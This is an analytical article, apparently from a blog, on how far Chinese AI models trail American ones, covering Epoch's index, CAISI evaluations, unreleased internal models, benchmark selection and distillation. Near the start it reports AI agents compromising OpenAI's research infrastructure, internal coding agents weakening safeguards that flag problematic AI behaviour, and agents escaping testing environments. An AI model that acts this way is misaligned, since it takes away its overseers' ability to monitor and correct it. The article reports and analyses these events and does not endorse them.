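Lin expected the next agents to decide how to act when their surroundings changed, without waiting for a person's instructions. In Geopolitechs' text, he says this is more dangerous than harmful speech, and gives the example of an AI throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared developing an agent to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities.

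Events soon bore him out. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. EconoTimes reported that California was suing the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their testing environments. The fact that these incidents happened at an American company is not evidence that Chinese agents behave better, because an agent has to be fairly capable to cause this kind of trouble, and its developer has to notice and report it.

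In his closing speech, Zhang Bo said that machines can already act, but that making them bear responsibility would be very difficult, and that people most fear machines becoming conscious. He questioned whether AI should align with human beings at all, since people are greedy and deceptive as well as virtuous. He thought the most important task was to govern the researchers and users. He also wanted company founders to make AI as widely available as water and electricity.

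### The physical world

Lin thought agents might handle tasks confined to a screen within the year. OpenAI's success rates show this was too optimistic.

He said the physical world would take three to five years, so it's too early to judge that prediction. He imagined AI directing robots to run experiments, learning from the results and choosing the next experiment, without people hired to do the manual work. Parts of this existed before the summit. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had GPT-4 plan chemical reactions and carry them out with laboratory equipment, although people still moved the samples between machines. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a version of its general-purpose Gemini model that controls robots. Combining these parts into a laboratory that runs for weeks is harder, partly because physical mistakes, such as dropping a sample, can't be undone by restoring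 a saved copy.

### Which country the advances came from

The most important of these advances came from American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have the clearest evidence of AI speeding up AI research, and OpenAI produced the October mathematics. This fits Yao's expectation that OpenAI was most likely to open the next paradigm, though no company has clearly done so yet.

Chinese laboratories contributed more to efficiency, especially with new attention mechanisms. Li had also hoped that Zhipu and Qwen would have their own "Claude moments" in 2026. Zhipu came close with the success of GLM-5.2 in front-end coding, though it was catching up in an area that Anthropic had already shown to be valuable.

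AI-assisted research could make catching up harder. Suppose AI makes an American laboratory 1.7 times as fast but doesn't help a Chinese rival that is eight months behind. After a year, the gap would grow to about 16 months of work at the rival's pace. The true effect is probably smaller, because Chinese laboratories have agents too, as Moonshot's use of an early Kimi K3 shows. It's hard to say how much time agents save them, because METR hasn't published an assessment of a Chinese laboratory like the one it made of Anthropic.

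## How far behind Chinese models are on public tests

The broadest public comparison of American and Chinese models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On it, Chinese models in 2026 took about seven months to match an American record, the same as the average for the previous three years. Estimates of the lag from other measures range from under two months to more than a year.

Kimi K3's standing against American models depends heavily on the measure. The day after Moonshot announced it in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026)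 put K3 less than two months behind on one index and about five months behind on another. A week after the release, British and American government testers found it far behind the best American models at hacking. These results can all be true because a model may be much better at building web pages than at breaking into a network.

These lags are all backward-looking. They measure how long ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking lag is how long Chinese models will take to reach the level of today's best American model. The two lags are equal if both countries improve at the same steady rate. If American models suddenly improve faster, the forward-looking lag grows at once, while the backward-looking lag hardly changes at first. As scaling01 points out, the forward-looking lag requires a forecast, so most published figures are backward-looking.

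### Epoch AI's index

The ECI combines many benchmarks using a method from Ho and colleagues. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general capability to its expected score. If the curve is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so models soon reach full marks and the test stops being useful. Because the benchmarks share one scale, Epoch can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if their scores come from different benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

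Epoch AI found that every record-holder on this scale from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

The same comparison is possible for this year with the scores Epoch AI used in a September 2026 analysis. The table lists American models that set a record, each with the first Chinese model to score at least as high and the time between the two releases.

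| American record | Release | ECI | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
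| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 September | More than 5.9 |

In the seven cases where a Chinese model matched a record, it took 7.1 months on average. That average leaves out records that no Chinese model had yet matched, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's, which had stood for almost six months by September. The later waits are mostly shorter, but they may not show progress because the unmatched records aren't counted.

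These figures are approximate, despite the decimals. K3 scored 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put it about three to seven months behind when it came out. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 in the data behind Epoch's seven-month average, but by September it was more than two points behind.

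Epoch AI has published a shorter lag for open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. It found that since January 2026, open-weight models have been an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed models. These averages seem to disagree, because eight points is about seven months of progress at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. Part of the reason is that American progress comes in jumps. American models gained almost five points between early October and mid-December 2025, so a Chinese model that had just matched the best American score from early October could be many points behind without being many months behind.

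The same problem is much larger in the most recent comparison. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. K3, the best Chinese model in the September data, scored almost 17 points lower. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of 14 months.

But American models had passed K3's level in March, with GPT-5.4 Pro, only eight months before Fable 5.2. Fourteen months is how long a Chinese developer at K3's level would need to reach 174 if it improved by 14 points a year. It is longer than eight months because the American record rose by about 15 points in those eight months, well above the usual rate.

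Comparing K3, a July model, with a November one is also a little unfair. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days after K3. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, K3.1 Pro would score about 161, a score that American models passed in April with GPT-5.5 Pro. It would then have been six months behind at release and 13 points below Fable 5.2 in November. This is only an extrapolation, but it is probably closer to China's true position than K3's score.

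### CAISI's eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluates AI models for the American government. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them used held-out questions, which the developers should not have been able to train on. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen.

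CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing people who answer exam questions of different difficulty. Its version has one equation:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the capability of model $i$, $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model $i$ solves task $j$. CAISI finds the values of $\theta$ and $\delta$ that best fit the models' results, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

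The odds of solving a task are $p/(1-p)$, which in this model equals $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI reports capability in points and says that 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so the ratio is:

$$3^{(1260-800)/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

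The tripling is a rounded figure. CAISI's later reports equate 400 points with a tenfold increase, which gives a ratio of about 14.

If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5, with 12.5 times the odds, has a 93% chance. If V4 Pro's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's is 58%. But if V4 Pro's chance is 97%, GPT-5.5's is less than three percentage points higher. Scores can also be close when a test mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones. If V4 Pro had a 99% chance on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest, it would score 50% overall and GPT-5.5 only about 56%.

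The actual scores show both large and tiny differences. The table gives them as percentages, together with CAISI's July results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

| Test | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 | No score |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 74 | 75 |
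| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 96 | 98 |

V4 Pro was at least 33 points behind on three tests and no more than seven points behind on the other six. The mathematics tests are a poor measure of who is ahead, because they consist of advanced high-school problems that all these models can nearly always solve.

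### How far to trust CAISI's figure

One objection is that different tests would have given a different lag, since three tests produce most of the gap. In DeepSeek's own comparisons, on benchmarks it selected, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose tests by their results. This rules out one kind of bias, but it doesn't show that five equally weighted fields are the right measure of capability. Someone who cared mainly about science would see a much smaller gap.

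CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers instead of through DeepSeek's own service, so a setup mistake could have lowered the model's scores. To check for this, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published result on GPQA Diamond. That is good evidence that the model was answering questions properly, but a multiple-choice test like GPQA wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in long agent tasks.

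Another possible problem is the limit on how much text an agent may use. V4 Pro had a budget of one million weighted tokens for each PortBench or hacking task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the weighting counts output in full, new input at 23%, and all input, including reread text, at a further 2%. An agent that rereads a 100,000-token record 100 times therefore uses a fifth of its budget on rereading. CAISI says it held budgets and agent software constant so that the results would be comparable. But equal token budgets don't account for price. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs, and a user could spend the savings on longer attempts.

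The equation also simplifies by treating every task as an equally good guide to capability. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. Epoch's index relaxes the assumption by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark.

The best reason to believe the eight-month estimate is that Epoch's index gives nearly the same result, even though Epoch is not a government body and uses a different mix of tests. V4 Pro scored 149.2 in April, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier.

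However, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher on Epoch's index. Its score of 151.0 put it between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, or five to six months behind. So eight months is a good estimate for DeepSeek in April 2026, but probably too long for China as a whole.

### CAISI on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before GLM-5.2. Epoch's scores imply a gap of about seven months. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Zhipu, and GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10% without it, so CAISI was making some effort to get the model's best results.

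CAISI changed its tests between the eight-month and six-month estimates, so the drop may not reflect rapid catching up. The July comparison no longer included abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest fields. On PortBench, the private test used in both reports, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so the lag there is only about four months. K3 did better still, although headlines gave the opposite impression. CAISI's joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 significantly below the newest American models. The report covers only hacking, so it gives no overall lag to compare with V4 Pro's eight months.

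One of its tests was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20.

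In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so it was easier to attack than a real company's.

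When the leading models are improving fast, a model can score far below them and be only a few months behind. In its report on GLM-5.2, two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38%. Those models came out in April and May, and K3's 32% is not far below either score. Since K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and somewhat worse than GPT-5.5, its hacking ability seems to match what American models reached between February and April, three to five months before its release. The comparison is rough, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the two reports. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the public couldn't use those models at the strength tested.

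### Why popular rankings show a smaller gap

K3 looked closest to the American leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, where it came third in July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. From those scores, scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The same calculation on the ECI gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting trend lines, which smooth out the effect of single releases, raised the two estimates to 2.9 and 6.1 months.

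scaling01 prefers the ECI for measuring general capability. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and its designers set the weights by hand without adjusting for difficulty. These are areas in which Chinese developers have worked especially hard. K3 was near the best American models at writing the low-level programs that run on AI chips, but on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. scaling01 still considers the Artificial Analysis index a good guide to everyday usefulness.

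Moonshot AI's K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that Artificial Analysis keeps fully private. It came second with 1,543 points, behind Fable 5 with 1,574, though it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. This result shows that not every private test makes Chinese models look much worse, as CAISI's held-out tests did.

The choice of index also affects the answer to the question Li asked at the summit. If the trends that scaling01 fitted in July continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, more than a year before the period he asked about begins, but will never catch up on the ECI. Neither forecast deserves much trust, since both extend a short series of releases well into the future.

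Comparing Artificial Analysis scores over time is difficult because the company keeps making the index harder. In April, K2.6 scored 54, three points behind the leading American models, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*. In July, K3 scored 57, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as a 13-point gain over K2.6, so K2.6's score must have fallen to 44 even though the model hadn't changed. By December, K3.1 Pro's score was only about 46.

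### What the percentages mean

Newspapers often describe the gap as a percentage. The best-known figure comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that in March Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7% (Caixin Global, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on a scale like Arena's, where people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one.

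A lead of 2.7% is about 39 points. On this kind of scale, the chance that a person prefers the higher-rated model is:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

So people would choose Opus 4.6 about 56 times in 100, ignoring ties. This is a small but real preference, and the 2.7% figure is a very poor measure of it because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the lead would still be 39 points and the chance still 56%, but the 2.7% would become more than 8%.

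Preferences are also a weak test of how well models do the hardest work. If someone asks for a recipe, both models will probably give a good one, and the person will choose based on style. Being able to solve a research problem helps a model in these comparisons only if people ask about such problems and can judge the answers.

According to the same source, DeepSeek-R1's deficit in February 2025 was 0.4%, or about six points. By Stanford's measure, the gap grew over the following year, even though the headline described near-parity.

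China Daily's figure of about 3% in October comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Its analysts put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, and attributed the latest fall to DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily did not name the tests behind these numbers, and they don't match any of the other measures well. The gap Stanford measured was already below 3% in March. Expressed as a percentage, the ECI gap was 5.5% at the time of the summit and nearly 10% in November, using K3's score.

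Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, told the newspaper that DeepSeek's breakthrough had cut the gap from two or three years to two or three months. The shorter figure fits K3's position on the Artificial Analysis index, but it is less than half the gap that Epoch and CAISI have found.

### Whether the lag has changed since January

On Epoch's index, the time Chinese models take to match an American record has stayed at about seven months, but the difference in score has changed much more. On the day of the summit, GPT-5.2 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 8.6 points. When K3 came out in July, Fable 5 led it by 5.2. By November, Fable 5.2 was almost 17 points above K3, or about 13 above the estimate for K3.1 Pro. Tang's warning that the gap might be widening looked wrong in July and looks much better now, although one exceptional model, Fable 5.2, accounts for a good deal of the change.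 Its score is right at the top of the range that Epoch's trend would have predicted for November.

CAISI's reports are inconclusive. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was worse at hacking and software engineering than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, even though Opus 4 was more than five months older. K2 Thinking beat both on one mathematics test, so CAISI's tests already showed before the summit that the gap varied by field. CAISI later estimated the lag at eight months and then six, but it tested different companies' models and removed a field from its tests, so the lag may have barely changed.

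The lag in hacking may have grown. CAISI's July comparison put GLM-5.2 about four months behind. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The two organisations use different tests, which may account for some of the increase.

The gap on Artificial Analysis' index is larger now than it was in the summer. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models in December. K3.1 Pro is about 19 points behind Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis scores at 65, so EconoTimes may have been comparing it with the models that led when it came out. A harder version of the index could account for part of the increase since the summer by spreading strong models further apart. K3.1 Pro's result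 was more favourable on a new measure called the Progress Index, where EconoTimes reported that it had taken only 93 days to reach the level of an American model.

Only Bloomberg Intelligence's series shows a large, steady improvement for China, and it ends before Fable 5.2. Stanford's figure is from March, so it doesn't cover changes since the summer.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. K3 was already eight months behind on the ECI by then, so this is not a very dramatic forecast. EconoTimes reported the same week that Zhipu might delay GLM-5.5, which people had expected in November, until 2027, and that Moonshot's next major release could take 12 months or longer instead of six. If no other Chinese developer releases a better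 model in the meantime, the lag will grow by a month every month.

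## What public comparisons miss: unreleased models, chosen benchmarks and distillation

All these estimates of the lag compare released models. CAISI, for example, based its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro on each country's most capable publicly released models. But American companies spent much of 2026 using stronger models than they sold, so their real lead was probably longer than the public one. A Chinese developer can also make the gap look smaller than it is by choosing which tests to report. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, does narrow the gap, but the company doing it depends on its rival's models.

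### Models that only their makers can use

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for that reason, the company gave it only to a small group of organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, 15 weeks after its staff got access to Mythos Preview.

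In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. About two months later, OpenAI still described the model's use as limited and internal.

In another case, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented a faster method for a basic logic problem, disproving a long-standing hypothesis about how hard the problem is. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. The paper doesn't identify the model, which may or may not have been Fable 5.2, released the following month.

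An unreleased model can also help its maker build the next one. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a September post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Sottiaux thought GPT-6 Astra had probably been OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and said it had brought some plans forward by six months. He was promoting his own company's product, so six months may be an overestimate.

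Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* uses a METR chart to estimate how much of Anthropic's lead comes from unreleased models. From late February to late September, the company's best internal model averaged about five points ahead of its best public one on the AECI capability index. If an AECI point is about the size of an ECI point, a five-point gain takes about four months at the long-run American rate, or just under three months at the faster 2026 rate. The internal model's lead over all public models was probably smaller, because OpenAI's best public model was sometimes better than Anthropic's.

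### How a holding period changes the lag

An invented timeline shows the effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | An American company's staff start using a new model |
| 1 April | The company releases it |
| 1 October | A Chinese company's staff start using an equally good model |
| 1 November | The Chinese company releases it |

Outsiders see a lag of seven months, from April to November. The real lag is nine months, from January to October. If $h$ is the time each company holds its model before release, then:

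$$\text{real lag} = \text{public lag} + h_{\text{US}} - h_{\text{China}}$$

The real figures for Mythos Preview are similar. If the estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the previous section is right, no Chinese model had matched Fable 5 on the ECI by early December. That was almost six months after Fable 5's release, but more than nine months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

Chinese companies hold models back too, though they have given few dates. Moonshot used an early version of K3 to write low-level chip software before the July release. Zhipu may already have a version of GLM-5.5, which it might delay until 2027. A company could also postpone a launch because it lacks the chips to serve customers.

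Still, Chinese developers probably hold their models back for less time. A developer that is behind has more to lose by waiting, because its model may be out of date by the time it appears. Chinese models have also been worse at hacking, so there has been less reason to withhold them. Tencent even released a preview of Hy4 more than two months before the full version.

The safeguards on released American models also hide some of their ability. Requests to Fable 5 about hacking, biology and chemistry go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's hacking tests, with the safeguards set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress. A tester who used only the public version could conclude that K3 was better at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use the less restricted Mythos.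 Outside hacking and biology, the safeguards seem to matter little. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

Tang worried that the gap might be growing. The hidden lead contributes to that growth only if companies hold models for longer before releasing them, and there are signs that they will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November on staff who doubted that their companies' newest models were safe to release. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might also delay releases or slow development, and that it had recently postponed one model's pretraining. Delayed releases would add to the hidden lead, though slower development would reduce the real lead.

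Some critics want to close the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to have been public for at least 90 days before that use. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel's and Brinton's rules would both make public comparisons more accurate and give Chinese companies earlier access to the best American models.

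### Benchmarks that a developer chooses

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would make it about two months behind, compared with eight months in CAISI's estimate. Both figures could come from honest scores. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by an average of 0.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and the five science and mathematics tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the other three tests. A developer that published only the first six results could truthfully say that it had caught up.

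Choosing which benchmark results to report can make a model look much closer to a rival, even if every score is real. Suppose a model is five points behind a rival on average, and the gap varies from test to test with a standard deviation of five points. If its developer reports only the half of the tests where the model compares best, it will seem to be about one point behind.

Contamination is a separate problem, in which test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, often because someone has posted them online. The developer may not know this has happened. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them, but has memorized the answers to 20. Its expected score is 20 plus 60% of the remaining 80, or 68.

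Held-out tests avoid this, and CAISI's two software tests allow a rough comparison. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 behind on the private PortBench. The bunching of scores near the top explains only part of this difference, because Opus 4.6's odds of success were about 1.3 times V4 Pro's on the public test and, if we treat PortBench scores as success rates, 1.9 times on the private one.

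That is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because V4 Pro may simply be worse at the kind of work PortBench tests. A better check would be to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones and see which models' scores fall.

Private questions can also leak when a tester sends them to a company's servers. CAISI avoided this with V4 Pro by running the model itself, but it couldn't do the same with closed American models. If any company has learned from testers' questions, it is therefore more likely to be an American one, and the measured gap would be too large. There is no evidence that this has happened.

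American developers choose their tests too. On the Mythos 5.2 page, Anthropic compares its models with OpenAI's on a hacking test, but the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so the comparison is weak. Still, a Chinese developer's own table will usually understate the national gap. Epoch AI and CAISI remove most of that error by choosing the tests themselves, so their estimates of the lag don't need another correction for it. Contamination can still affect the public tests they use.

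### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce the same answers. If $x$ is a prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. That token adds 2.3 to the loss when $p$ is 10%, but only 0.1 once training raises $p$ to 90%.

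Distillation can save a lot of compute. Suppose a student model solves a hard programming problem once in 50 attempts. In reinforcement learning, it would need about 50 attempts to get one success it could learn from, whereas a good teacher model might provide a worked solution on its first. The teacher's answers are also cheap. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a billion tokens would cost $50,000.

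Companies often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models against their owners' terms. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April, Mahmood cited a memo that OpenAI had sent the committee in February. Later in April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to extract American models' abilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

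### The September advisory

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). The list includes Tang's company, Yang Zhilin's company and Lin's former employer, but not Yao's employer, Tencent.

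The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, shared premium subscriptions and resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. If an American company blocked one route, software switched to another.

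The agencies listed the models each developer had used and often the skills it had copied. Moonshot allegedly trained K2 with data from GPT-4o and K3 with a significant amount of data from Fable 5. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

These details make the accusation more credible, but the lists don't show how much any model improved. One list includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 can't have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

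The claim about K3 could be true, but Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5. It released K3 just over five weeks after Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for part of the summer. K3's pretraining was probably finished or nearly finished when Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5's answers could have helped mainly in the last stages of training. Those stages matter a great deal for coding and agent work, where K3 did especially well. But Chinese developers had also concentrated on those areas, so K3's results there are consistent with either explanation.

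The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed China's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, according to Osmonbekov. Brendan Burke, the Futurum analyst, credited more efficient attention, which he said cut the calculations by a factor of ten. The efficiency gains are real, but they don't rule out distillation, because a company can design more efficient attention and still train its model on Claude's answers.

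*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) quotes Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, as saying in July that the United States was six to nine months ahead and could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" without distillation. By his estimate, distillation cut the American lead by about half. Chhabra did not explain how he calculated this, and Anthropic was campaigning for tighter export controls.

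Lin's estimate of the compute shortage, which runs from tenfold to a hundredfold, is too broad to show how much distillation has reduced the lag. A tenfold shortage would produce roughly the lag we see even if distillation had no effect. If the shortage is a hundredfold, the expected lag is about 17 months, and Chhabra's estimate looks reasonable.

### Following a teacher and passing it

Distillation helps a company stay close behind American developers, because it can learn from each new model they release. But the company has to wait for the release, collect the model's answers and train on them, while the American developer works on its next model. If Anthropic keeps a model private for 15 weeks, distillers without access to it start 15 weeks later.

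A distilled copy may also be incomplete. The student model is trained on the teacher's answers but not on the experiments that produced the teacher, and it may do badly on tasks unlike those in its training data. Kratsios said that foreign groups couldn't reproduce the full abilities of American models but sold similar models more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

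However, a student can become better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a programming task in three attempts out of ten. The developer can check the answers automatically and train the student only on the three that work, so the student may learn to solve the task more often than the teacher. The student can then improve further through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers even if the teacher would not have given them. A developer can also combine the best skills of several teachers, which the agencies say Chinese companies have tried to do.

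American companies also train on models' outputs. Anthropic used synthetic data from other models in training Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. This shows that training partly on models' outputs needn't limit a new model to the level of earlier ones, though it doesn't show that synthetic data caused the improvement. The main difficulty for a Chinese company is that surpassing its teacher model takes more reinforcement learning and more experiments, and so more of the research compute that Lin said it lacked. Distillation might free some compute for that work.

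### What American companies and the government have done

Fable 5 came with a classifier, a separate AI system that looks for signs of distillation. If it flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. Chhabra said Anthropic was shutting down "on the order of millions of accounts per week". This may mean that detection works well, or that distillers can easily replace the accounts they lose.

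Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building highly capable AI, at first without telling users when it did so. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the policy. Fable 5 now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user either way.

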